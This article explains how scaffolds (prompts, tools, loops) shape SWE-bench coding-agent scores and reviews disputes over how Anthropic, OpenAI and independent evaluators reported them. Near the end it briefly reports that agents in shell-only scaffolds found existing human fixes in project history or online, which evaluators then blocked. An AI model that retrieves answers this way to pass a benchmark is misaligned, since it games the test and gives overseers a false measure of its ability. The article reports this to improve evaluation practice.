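# How scaffolds affect coding-agent benchmark scores, and the dispute over how AI labs report them

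## SWE-bench and the first scaffolds, 2023–2024

A coding-agent benchmark measures how well an AI system can change real software. Each task supplies a repository (the full source code of a project) and a description of a bug or missing feature. The system produces a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. Separate software then applies the patch and runs tests, and the headline score is the share of tasks whose tests pass.

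A language model cannot do such a task alone, because it only takes in and produces text and cannot open a file or run a program. The scaffold is the software that does these things for it. It contains the prompts that explain the task, the tools the model can call, the loop that runs each call and returns the result for another turn, and the rules for how much of the earlier exchange stays in the model's input. Many sources call it a "harness". The grader, which some sources confusingly call the "evaluation harness", is separate software that runs only after the patch is finished. A benchmark run therefore measures the model, its scaffold and its settings together. The same model can earn very different scores in different scaffolds, and people have disputed how AI companies should report these scores since they became a standard part of new model announcements.

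SWE-bench is the benchmark at the centre of that dispute. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and included tests. Most developers of early scaffolds used SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes that was cheaper to run. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, has 500 tasks screened by human developers.

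All three have more than one kind of score. A single-attempt score, or pass@1, is the share of tasks solved when the system submits one patch per task for grading. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Coverage can only rise with k, and it overstates how well a system would do in practice, where somebody still has to pick out the correct patch. Parallel sampling with selection lies between the two, since the system makes several attempts but submits only one, chosen without access to the hidden tests.

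### From issue to verdict

One task from Jimenez and colleagues' paper concerns Sphinx, a documentation generator. A user had reported that a Sphinx extension formatted the "Other Parameters" section incorrectly when a certain setting was on. The researchers tested SWE-Llama, an open model they had trained to write patches. Its prompt contained the issue text, some instructions and the full contents of the code that the human fix had changed, 1,558 lines in all. SWE-Llama's patch edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on.

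The grader resets the repository to its state before the human fix and installs the project. It then adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The patch must pass every test on two lists, with no partial credit. Fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, check that the reported problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after, check that nothing else has broken. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and the model sees none of them. In the Sphinx task, one test checked the documentation generated with the setting off, and the patch failed.

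The scaffold in these first experiments was minimal. A standard search algorithm picked files that shared words with the issue, a script pasted them into one prompt, and the model answered once. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. Small changes to the prompt affected the score. When the researchers raised the limit on pasted code from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens (word fragments, the units in which models read text), the prompt held more of the right files, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%. It rose to 4.8% when they supplied exactly the files that the human fix had edited, and to 5.9% when they cut those files down to the edited lines and 15 lines either side. The last two figures depend on knowing the answer, so they don't count as real scores. They do suggest that Claude 2 failed many tasks because it could not find the relevant code in a long prompt, a problem that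 software around the model can ease.

### SWE-agent: an interface made for a model

The following spring, much the same Princeton group took up that problem in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which let the model work in a loop. At each turn the model wrote a short thought and one command, the scaffold ran the command, and the output began the next turn. The simplest way to do this is to give the model a Linux shell, the text window in which programmers type commands. Yang and colleagues argued that the shell works well for people but poorly for models, so they built an "agent-computer interface" on top of it. Four parts of this interface matter most.

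The file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers, the length of the file and the number of lines hidden above and below. The usual shell command prints the whole file. A person can skip the irrelevant parts, but every line takes up room in a model's limited context window (the text it can take in at once), and irrelevant text made models of that time perform worse.

SWE-agent's edit command takes a first line, a last line and the replacement text, then displays the changed passage. In the shell, changing several lines means rewriting the whole file or writing several intricate substitution commands, and neither method shows whether the change worked. SWE-agent also checks the syntax of every edit. If an edit introduces an error such as bad indentation, the scaffold undoes the edit and returns the error message, the code as it would have looked after the edit, and the original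 code. GPT-4 Turbo made at least one edit that failed the check in 51.7% of its runs on the full benchmark.

Search commands return at most 50 results. If a query matches more, the model gets no results, only a suggestion to write a narrower query. Finally, the scaffold trims the history by keeping the five most recent outputs in full and collapsing each older one into a single line. This saves room and removes outdated views of files that the model has since changed.

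With SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, solved 12.47% of the full benchmark in single attempts, against 1.31% with the one-prompt retrieval method. On Lite, it solved 18.0%, against 2.67% with retrieval. An agent with only the shell scored 11.0% on Lite when its prompt included a worked demonstration of another task, and 7.33% when it did not. Yang and colleagues put the gain over the shell at 10.7 percentage points, but they compared SWE-agent with a demonstration to a shell agent without one. The gap was 7 points when both agents had a demonstration and 9 when neither did. So letting the model act and see results accounted for more of the rise from 2.67% to 18.0% than the specially made interface did.

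The scaffold also changed which model scored higher. With retrieval, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo on the full benchmark, 3.79% to 1.31%, but with SWE-agent it lost, 10.46% to 12.47%. Yang and colleagues had designed SWE-agent's interface around GPT-4 Turbo, which may account for some of the reversal.

To find out which parts mattered, they altered one at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on Lite again.

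| Part | Change | Score on Lite | Difference from 18.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Editing | Edit command without syntax check | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| File viewer | 30 lines at a time | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| File viewer | Whole file at once | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| Search | Matches shown one by one | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| History | All earlier outputs kept | 15.0% | −3.0 |
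| Prompt | No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |

In the search rows, showing matches one by one, as an ordinary code editor does, was worse than having no search commands. The model tended to keep requesting the next match until it had looked at every one, which used up its budget.

Some of these differences are small. One point on Lite is three tasks, and six reruns of the unaltered system scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so the five tasks lost without a demonstration are weak evidence. The 23 lost without the edit command are stronger evidence. Experiments in 2026 measured this variation between reruns more thoroughly. The defaults had also been tuned on a small development set, where a 100-line window scored 15.1% and a 200-line window 10.8%, with everything else equal. Changing a tuned setting in either direction will usually lower the score, and the table doesn't show how the same changes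 would have affected another model. A later release from the same group dropped every tool but the shell because, according to SWE-agent's *mini swe agent*, more capable models no longer needed most of them.

The average score hardly changed across the six reruns, but the set of solved tasks changed a good deal. A single attempt solved 17.9% of tasks, and six attempts together solved 32.7%. A perfect method for choosing among the six attempts would therefore have added almost 15 points, more than the interface had added over the plain shell.

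### Agentless: a pipeline without choices

Other scaffolds were already using repeated attempts to raise their scores. Aider (2024), an open-source coding tool, solved 20.3% of SWE-bench Lite on the first attempt with OpenAI's newer model GPT-4o, and 23.6% after adding a second attempt with Anthropic's Opus. The scaffold that made the fullest use of repeated sampling came from designers who doubted that models should direct the process at all.

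An agent like SWE-agent may take 30 or 40 turns, each depending on the ones before. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Agentless* that models at the time were bad at planning such a sequence and at noticing their mistakes, so one bad step spoiled the steps that followed. SWE-agent's records fit this argument: attempted edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure. Xia and colleagues therefore fixed the order of steps in advance, so the model completes each step but never decides what to do next.

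1. **Files.** The scaffold gives the model the issue and a tree of the repository's file names, and the model lists the files most likely to need a change. A second search compares the meaning of the issue with passages of code. The scaffold merges the two lists and keeps three files.
2. **Classes and functions.** For those files the model sees only a skeleton, the opening lines of each class and function without the code inside, and names the relevant ones.
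3. **Lines.** The model now reads the code of those classes and functions in full and marks where to edit. The scaffold repeats this step to obtain four sets of locations.
4. **Patches.** For each set, the model receives the marked code with ten lines of context on either side and writes ten patches. That makes 40 per task.
5. **Reproduction tests.** The model writes up to 40 small programs meant to trigger the reported bug. The scaffold runs them on the unrepaired code, discards any that do not trigger it and keeps the most common of the rest.
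6. **Filtering.** The scaffold runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. Of these it keeps the ones that pass the reproduction test, unless none does.
7. **Vote.** It strips out differences of spacing and comments, counts identical patches and submits the most frequent.

Narrowing the view in stages helped for the same reason that SWE-agent's 100-line window did. After the second step, the right location was still in view for 58.3% of tasks when the model had read file skeletons and 53.7% when it had read complete files, which cost seven times as much.

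With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, or 32.0%, at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent with the same model had solved 18.3% at $2.53 per task. Xia and colleagues could call theirs the best open-source result. Many concluded that a fixed pipeline, in which the model chooses no actions, had beaten far more elaborate agents.

Agentless did lead the open-source field in 2024, but not every rival was far behind. AutoCodeRover-v2, an open agent that also used GPT-4o, had solved 92 tasks, four fewer than Agentless. Eight closed systems scored higher than Agentless, up to 43.0%, and one of them, MentatBot, reached 38.0% with GPT-4o. Most developers of closed systems published only the patches, so outsiders could not check how the systems had produced them. The closed agents also kept an advantage on issues that didn't indicate where the fault was, for which freedom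 to search ought to help.

The comparison with SWE-agent also does not isolate the effect of taking choices away from the model, because SWE-agent made one attempt per task, while Agentless wrote 40 patches and selected one. Xia and colleagues measured how much the selection helped. Voting alone solved 77 tasks. Filtering by existing tests raised that to 81, and adding reproduction tests raised it to 96. With the same filters but only four patches, Agentless solved 80. At least one of the 40 patches was correct for 126 tasks, a coverage of 42.0%, so even the full procedure missed 30 tasks for which it had a correct patch. SWE-agent's coverage over six runs with GPT-4 Turbo was 32.7%, about equal to the final score of Agentless. Much of the difference between the two scaffolds' scores therefore seems to come from selecting among several attempts. Anthropic later used a similar filter for some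 of the scores it reported.

The reproduction tests helped to rank patches even though many were faulty. Agentless produced one for 213 tasks, but only 94 of these tests gave the correct result when run on the human fix. At the request of the SWE-bench maintainers, Xia and colleagues did not filter patches with the benchmark's own list of pass-to-pass tests, and instead had the model work out which existing tests should still pass. Using the official list would have raised the result from 96 to 98 solved tasks. The difference is small, but it shows that a scaffold can benefit from the grader's information without access to the fail-to-pass tests.

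A stronger model also raised the score. In December 2024 the developers ran the pipeline with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAutoCoder's *Agentless* (2024) lists a score of 40.7% on SWE-bench Lite, almost 9 points higher than with GPT-4o.

### SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's warning

OpenAI used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it tracks dangerous capabilities, as one sign of whether a model could act autonomously at the "Medium" level of risk. Scores that were too low could therefore make a model seem safer than it was. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes tasks that were nearly impossible because of flaws in the tasks themselves. In one, the issue was that the library scikit-learn ignored a certain option. To pass the hidden test, a solution had to give a deprecation warning in the exact words that the project's developers had settled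 on later, in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI hired 93 developers with experience in Python to screen 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped any task that received a 2 or 3 from any of them on either question. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, including some sound ones, as OpenAI conceded. It chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest, favouring the few that would take a developer more than an hour. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators also released a new grader, which runs every task in a standard container so that a good patch is less likely to fail because of a faulty installation.

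OpenAI then ran GPT-4o in several open-source scaffolds. Agentless scored highest at 33.2%, about twice GPT-4o's 16% on the original benchmark. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, gives the same model's score with SWE-agent as 23%. The choice of scaffold therefore changed the score by about 10 points on identical tasks. By the time Xia and colleagues revised their paper in October, a newer version of Agentless had reached 38.8%, widening the gap to more than 15 points. These figures are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, mostly with default settings. Verified still became the set on which companies reported their results, until OpenAI withdrew from it in 2026.

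Repairing the tasks removed one reason that SWE-bench underestimated models' abilities, but OpenAI warned that the scaffold was another. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% with an early retrieval method to 28.3% with CodeR, an agent scaffold. The retrieval method used a single prompt with no tools, so this range exaggerates the differences between agents. SWE-agent with GPT-4 scored 18.0%, about 10 points below CodeR. The high end matters more for risk assessment because anyone can make a released model more capable by writing a better scaffold. OpenAI concluded that it had to keep repeating its evaluations, including after a model's training had ended.

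## How AI labs reported their own scores, from late 2024

By late 2024, the labs that train the leading models were running SWE-bench Verified themselves and putting their scores near the top of their launch announcements. They mostly used their own scaffolds, which they described in footnotes and appendices. The details in those notes explain much of the difference between headline scores.

### Anthropic's two-tool scaffold

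In October 2024 Anthropic reported that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with a previous best of 45%. It also stated that scores on the benchmark measure the whole agent, not just the model.

Anthropic built its scaffold on SWE-agent's code but gave the model only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. A short prompt suggested an approach, but unlike Agentless, the scaffold did not fix the order of the steps. The model worked until it decided it had finished or until it filled its 200,000-token context window.

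Anthropic gave the model only two tools but tuned them carefully. Its engineers looked for ways a model might misread the tool descriptions and rewrote them to prevent mistakes. Models sometimes got file paths wrong after moving to another directory, so the edit tool accepted only full paths. The engineers also tried several editing methods and found string replacement the most reliable. The model supplies the old passage and the new one, and the edit goes through only if the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise the model gets an error message and can try again. Anthropic published the prompt and both tool specifications, so outsiders could rebuild the set-up. It also warned about cost, since many successful runs took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens.

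Anthropic ran some of its older models in the same scaffold. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's results, lists Claude 3 Opus at 22.0%. Scores from one scaffold are better evidence of how models differ than scores from different companies, although Anthropic had optimised this scaffold for the newer model.

Later launches changed the set-up in small ways. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, announced in February 2025 in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic added a third tool, a "planning tool". Sources give two single-attempt scores for this model, 62.3% and 63.7%. The lower score probably counts 11 unused tasks as failures, since Anthropic used only 489 of the 500 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A score of 63.7% on 489 tasks is about 311 solved, and 311 out of 500 is 62.2%, which matches the lower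 score to within rounding.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. *Introducing Claude 4* reports that they scored 72.5% and 72.7%, respectively, in tests that returned to two tools and the full 500 tasks. Both models were tested without their "extended thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before acting.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% in September 2025. Anthropic again used the two tools, but this time it allowed the model 200,000 tokens of thinking and added two sentences to the prompt. The first read "You should use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times", and the second told the model to write its own tests before attempting the problem. Anthropic called the addition minor but gave no score without it. The published figures therefore don't separate the effects of the new model, the new prompt and the extra thinking on the 4.5-point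 rise over Sonnet 4.

In other respects the Sonnet 4.5 figure was reported more carefully than earlier ones. It was an average over ten runs, which removes much of the luck of a single run. Anthropic also got 78.2% with a million-token context window, but it kept the lower score as its main result because the larger window had been linked to recent technical problems with its service.

### "High compute" scores

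For several of these models Anthropic also gave a second, higher number under the label "high compute". The procedure has three steps:

1. The system makes several attempts at the task in parallel.
2. It runs the tests already present in the repository and discards any patch that breaks them.
3. An internal scoring model picks the best of the remaining patches, and the system submits that one.

This is parallel sampling with selection, and Anthropic compared the second step to the filter in Agentless. Anthropic said it used no information from the hidden tests, so the result is a legitimate score, but for a different and more expensive system.

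| Model | Single attempt | "High compute" | Set-up for the single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 49% | none | Two tools |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% or 63.7% | about 70% | Two tools and a planning tool; 489 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | Two tools, no extended thinking |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | Two tools, no extended thinking |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 79.4% | Two tools, no extended thinking |
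| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | Two tools, 200,000 tokens of thinking, longer prompt |

The "high compute" figure for Opus 4.1 comes from Anthropic's later chart, which Buntz (2025) reported in *‘Best coding model’ or just better?* for the trade magazine *R&D World*. For models from Opus 4 onwards, the "high compute" procedure added between 4.8 and 7.5 points. Sonnet 4 with "high compute" beat a single attempt by its successor, Sonnet 4.5, by 3 points. A reader who compared one company's "high compute" score with another's single-attempt score could easily rank the models wrongly.

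Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts, the coverage or the cost. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports all three for a similar system, so it is the best guide to how such scores arise. In that system, a cheap model first reads every Python file in the repository outside the test folders and flags the relevant ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then makes ten separate attempts. In each, it writes a script that tests for the reported bug and a patch that should fix it, then revises both based on the results of running them. To choose a patch, the system runs all ten scripts on all ten patches and keeps the three patches that pass the most. Claude then writes further tests to distinguish those three and picks one.

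At least one of the ten patches was correct for 69.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Picking a patch at random would have scored 45.8%. The selection procedure scored 57.4%, about halfway between random picking and always picking a correct patch when there was one. For 62 tasks, the system generated a correct patch but submitted a wrong one. The run cost about $2,300, or $4.60 per task. Generating the tests and patches accounted for almost 80% of the cost, and the final selection for less than 6%.

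A better tool, such as SWE-agent's edit command, changes what happens during an attempt, so it can help the model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't. Running more attempts and selecting one to submit cannot raise the score above coverage, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves, and each extra attempt adds to the cost.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's simple scaffold scored 49% in a single attempt. CodeMonkeys, a far more elaborate system using the same model, would have scored 45.8% if one of its patches had been chosen at random. It scored 8 points more than Anthropic's scaffold only because it had nine more attempts and a way of choosing among them.

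Ehrlich and colleagues pooled their own final patches with those of the four leading entries on the public leaderboard. The pool contained a correct patch for 80.8% of tasks. Their selector, choosing from this pool, scored 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the best single entry. They pointed out that the 80.8% was not comparable with the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for its o3 model, because OpenAI's figure was for a single attempt.

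### OpenAI's 477 tasks

OpenAI's scores raised a different problem, because for a long time the company left out 23 of the 500 tasks. A footnote in *Introducing GPT‑5* describes a fixed subset of 477 tasks that the company had validated on its own infrastructure. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) names the 23 omitted tasks and explains that their solutions did not reliably pass on that infrastructure.

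The omission matters when readers compare an OpenAI score with a score on all 500 tasks. A model that scores *s* on the subset solved 477*s* tasks. On the full set it would score at least 477*s*/500, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and at most (477*s* + 23)/500, if it solved them all. The bounds are always 4.6 percentage points apart.

| OpenAI model | Score on 477 tasks | Possible score on 500 | Anthropic model for comparison |
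|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 69.1% | 65.9% to 70.5% | Claude Sonnet 4, 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5% to 76.1% | Claude Opus 4.1, 74.5% |

The missing tasks could have changed the order of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but not that of o3 and Sonnet 4. GPT-5 appeared to lead Opus 4.1 by 0.4 points when OpenAI launched it on 7 August 2025, two days after Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported 74.5%.

The 23 tasks that OpenAI dropped were not a random sample. Seven came from the plotting library Matplotlib and two from the web framework Django. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, counted 34 Matplotlib tasks and 231 Django tasks in the full benchmark. OpenAI had dropped about a fifth of the Matplotlib tasks and less than 1% of the Django ones, so nobody could safely assume that GPT-5 would do as well on the missing tasks as on the rest.

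Anthropic had been noting the difference since May, in the small print under its charts. The complaint became more pointed when GPT-5 launched. *GPT-5s Are Alive* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes a calculation by a commentator, identified only as Graham, who counted all 23 tasks as failures. The result is the lower bound in the table, and it put GPT-5 below Claude Sonnet 4. Mowshowitz called the calculation "maximally uncharitable" and thought it invalid, but advised readers to wait for third-party results.

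In *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (September 2025), OpenAI said it had fixed an infrastructure problem that had kept some tasks from running, and would now report results on all 500. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's new score at high reasoning effort as 72.8%.

On the full benchmark, GPT-5 scored 72.8%, which was 1.7 points behind Opus 4.1 and about level with Sonnet 4 at 72.7%. The 71.5% estimate, which had been considered uncharitable, was closer to this result than the headline score of 74.9%. If nothing else changed between the two measurements, GPT-5 solved about 7 of the 23 missing tasks, a much lower rate than on the rest. This is a rough inference, because two runs of the same system can differ by several tasks. But OpenAI had disclosed the omission and gave a technical reason for it, and other evaluators also left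 tasks out. Epoch AI excluded 16 tasks that would not run reliably and described the practice as fairly common.

### The dispute over a lab's own set-up

Critics object first to charts that compare unlike systems. Anthropic's chart for Sonnet 4.5 included its 82.0% from parallel attempts, marked with an asterisk, next to single-run scores for OpenAI's and Google's models. Buntz explained the asterisk and called the 77.2% the more conservative baseline. In the same announcement, Anthropic compared models on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but quoted Google's scores from an older version of the scaffold than it used for its own. OpenAI's launch posts for GPT-5 avoided the problem by comparing GPT-5 only with OpenAI's models, so readers had to make the comparison with Claude themselves, without a common set of tasks.

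A second complaint is that outsiders cannot rebuild a set-up when part of it is secret. Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, copied the design that Anthropic had published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1*, its engineers say they had to work out what Anthropic's unpublished planning tool did. They reached 65.4%, using OpenAI's o1 to combine the results of several attempts. This was a little above Anthropic's single-attempt score and well below its "high compute" score. The result doesn't cast doubt on either Anthropic score, but an outsider who falls short of the higher one cannot tell whether the planning tool, the scoring model or the number of attempts is responsible.

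Neither company gave a price per task beside its headline score, though OpenAI did say that GPT-5 used 22% fewer output tokens and 45% fewer tool calls than o3 at high effort. Even without parallel attempts, the amount of compute used can decide which model ranks first. In November 2025, OpenAI reported scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at two levels of reasoning effort. Willison noted that the model scored 76.5% at "high" and 77.9% at a new level called "xhigh". Sonnet 4.5's score, 77.2%, fell between the two.

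Labs also tuned their prompts to the benchmark. Anthropic asked its model to make more than 100 tool calls, which suits a benchmark that scores only the hidden tests and ignores cost. A developer with a budget might well leave that instruction out. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed thorough checking, but withheld it from o3 because it had not helped that model. Giving each model the prompt that suits it is a reasonable way to find out what each can do, but it means the 5.8-point gain from o3 to GPT-5 includes whatever the prompt contributed. Neither prompt contains information about particular tasks, so this is a much milder problem than training on the answers. OpenAI also found that the format of tool calls hardly mattered, with GPT-5 scoring about the same in plain text as in a structured data format.

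The labs have a reasonable case for testing in their own scaffolds. People who use these models for programming use a complete agent, and companies increasingly develop the model and the scaffold to work together. OpenAI built GPT-5-Codex for its Codex products and recommended it only for coding in Codex or similar environments, so a score from a very different scaffold would reflect a use that OpenAI advised against. The argument applies less well to Anthropic, which was selling its own coding agent, Claude Code, but reported scores from the plain two-tool scaffold and used an internal scoring model to get its highest scores.

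A poor scaffold can also understate what a model can do, as OpenAI warned in 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* later supported this warning. It found that GPT models consistently scored higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in a plain command-line one, by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-5. Willison made the related point that tests giving every model the same prompt are fair but leave out the quality of the scaffold and prompt that a lab would supply. Both points are good reasons for a lab to publish a score from its own set-up, but they don't justify publishing only that score, since the lab could also run a common scaffold and report both results.

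The labs disclosed a lot. Anthropic described its three-step procedure and quoted the added prompt word for word, and OpenAI named all 23 tasks. Most of the criticism above relies on facts the companies supplied themselves, so the charge that they concealed their methods is too strong. A more accurate complaint is that their disclosures were incomplete on the number of attempts and the cost, which mattered most, and appeared far from the charts that people copied and shared.

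### OpenAI abandons the benchmark

As scores rose, the differences between successive models shrank to the size of the differences between set-ups. Keenable counts gains of 9 to 16 points per release early in Anthropic's record and 0.5 to 3.7 points later. Switching from "high" to "xhigh" effort had moved OpenAI's score by 1.4 points, as much as some new models did. The last entry in Anthropic's record, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, is 81.42%, averaged over 25 runs with a modified prompt. The two decimal places suggest more precision than a comparison with another company's model could support.

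That same month, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* attributes the decision to flawed tests and to models' exposure to the tasks during training. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. The most common fault was a test so strict that it rejected working solutions, which the 2024 screening had aimed to remove. Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had not seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%.

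OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer, similar benchmark. Changing the tasks did not standardise the scaffolds, and OpenAI and Anthropic both later published their own scores on it.

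## Common scaffolds run by independent evaluators, 2025–2026

Independent evaluators could not make the labs agree on a scaffold, so from 2025 several groups ran the labs' models themselves, using one common scaffold with the same prompt, tools and limits for every model. A difference between two models' scores then can't be due to one company writing better tools or paying for more attempts. However, the scaffold may still suit some models better than others.

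### A shell and nothing else

The SWE-bench team chose mini-SWE-agent, a simpler successor to SWE-agent that gives the model only a shell. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, puts the program at roughly 100 lines of Python. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) puts it at about 9,000 lines, presumably counting the whole package.

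The SWE-bench team publishes the results as a "bash only" ranking, alongside a full leaderboard open to any kind of system. The team uses one configuration for all models and does not tune it for higher scores, but the scaffold has changed over time. Versions 1.x extracted each command from the model's text and, where possible, set the temperature (the randomness of the output) to zero. Versions 2.x receive commands through the structured tool calls that model providers support, and do not set the temperature. The ranking can include scores from both, which the team warns are not necessarily comparable.

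Vals AI, a company that tests models, also settled on mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. GPT-5 scored 69.0% in it, compared with 68.8% in Vals AI's earlier common set-up with a suite of tools. The extra tools therefore seem to have made little difference to that model. Guo and colleagues cite a score of 65.0% for GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent at medium reasoning effort, 4 points below Vals AI's result, so settings and chance still matter when the scaffold is fixed.

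### Epoch AI's set-up

Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified for its benchmarking hub, a public collection of test results. It publishes its task definitions and, for each run, a log of every exchange with the model, the grading and the token count. Readers must solve a CAPTCHA to open the logs, a step meant to keep the logs out of training data. Outsiders can use these records to check why a model failed a task, which they cannot do from a lab's footnote.

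Epoch AI gives each model a shell and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's format and one in OpenAI's. It chose them because they have public specifications and many developers have adopted them. The prompt describes the issue, the repository, the tools and the token budget. Epoch AI also uses the prompt to instruct the model not to modify the tests, because the grader uses the project's own tests and could reject a sound fix that renamed a method those tests call.

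The budget is 2 million tokens of new input and output, plus 20 million tokens reread from a cache. The model rereads the whole exchange at every turn, so token use grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Epoch has seen models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as when a model gets stuck in a loop.

The container has no network access, and Epoch deletes any project history later than the issue because it includes the human fix. The precaution is necessary because agents in shell-only scaffolds have found existing fixes in the project history or on the network, according to records collected by the Center for AI Safety. The center blocked both routes before running models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks in Terminus-2, another shell-only scaffold.

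Epoch scores models on 484 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Leaving out 16 tasks could shift a score by up to 3.2 points, but the real effect is probably far smaller. At least one model had solved 11 of the 16 in the bash-only ranking, and without them GPT-5 Mini's score there would fall from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### "Scaffolds matter as much as models"

In their June 2025 review for Epoch, Brand and Denain argued that a SWE-bench Verified score reflects the scaffold as much as the model. They wrote that a good scaffold can raise performance "by up to 20%", but the three examples in their footnote do not fit that figure well.

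| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2%, custom scaffold | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23%, SWE-agent | 33.2%, Agentless | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33%, Epoch's tools | 57.6%, Agentless (reported by DeepSeek) | 24.6 |

The gap for R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, exceeds 20 points, a relative increase of about 75%. None of the three examples isolates the effect of the scaffold's tools and prompts, because Agentless selects among many patches and the higher Claude score matches Anthropic's "high compute" result. Brand and Denain recommended watching single-attempt scores, which are closer to what users of a tool like Claude Code experience.

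According to a December 2025 post in Epoch AI's newsletter, switching the scaffold changed the score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both figures are maximums, so they don't show how much a score usually changes. According to the post, the scaffold is the largest single influence on performance, and weaker models are especially sensitive to it.

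Whether scaffolds matter "as much as" models depends on the models being compared. When Vals AI ran models with a single scaffold, scores ranged from 7.8% to 97.0%, a far wider range than changing scaffolds has produced for any one model. But among the leading models in a given month, an 11-point difference is enough to reorder the whole ranking.

### Why a common scaffold is not neutral

Epoch's first set-up used tools from SWE-agent. Brand and Denain reported that some models often could not call those tools, and each failure counted as an unsolved task. They explained that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others. This may account for part of DeepSeek's 24.6-point gap, though they did not say how much. A score of 33% in those conditions partly measures whether a model can use an unfamiliar command format, which matters little to people who will use the model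 with other tools.

Epoch rebuilt the set-up on 12 February 2026, changing the scaffold, the containers and the token limits. It reported in its change log that scores improved "significantly" when it retested key models, but it didn't list the scores from before and after. The models had not changed, so the old scores had understated what at least some of them could do. Because Epoch made all three changes at once, the improvement can't be credited to the scaffold alone. The default graph now leaves out all results from the older version.

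The rebuild did not close the gap with the labs' reported scores. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post based on Epoch's announcement, puts GPT-5.1 at 68% in Epoch's run, against 76.3% reported by OpenAI. It puts GPT-5.2 at 74%, against the 80.0% that Guo and colleagues list from published lab results. A blog is a weak source, but Vals AI's scores were also below the labs', at 69.8% for GPT-5.1 and 75.8% for GPT-5.2. The evaluators may have used less reasoning effort than OpenAI did, so the post goes too far in attributing the whole difference to the scaffold.

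On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 outscores GPT-5.4 when both run in a common scaffold, but trails it in the companies' own figures. The Center for AI Safety ran both models in Terminus-2, a plain command-line scaffold, and measured 56.7% for Opus 4.6 and 50.5% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic reported 53.4% for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 mini fell further below OpenAI's reported score, with 38.3% in Terminus-2 and 50.7% when the Center ran it in OpenAI's Codex, compared with 54.4% in OpenAI's report.

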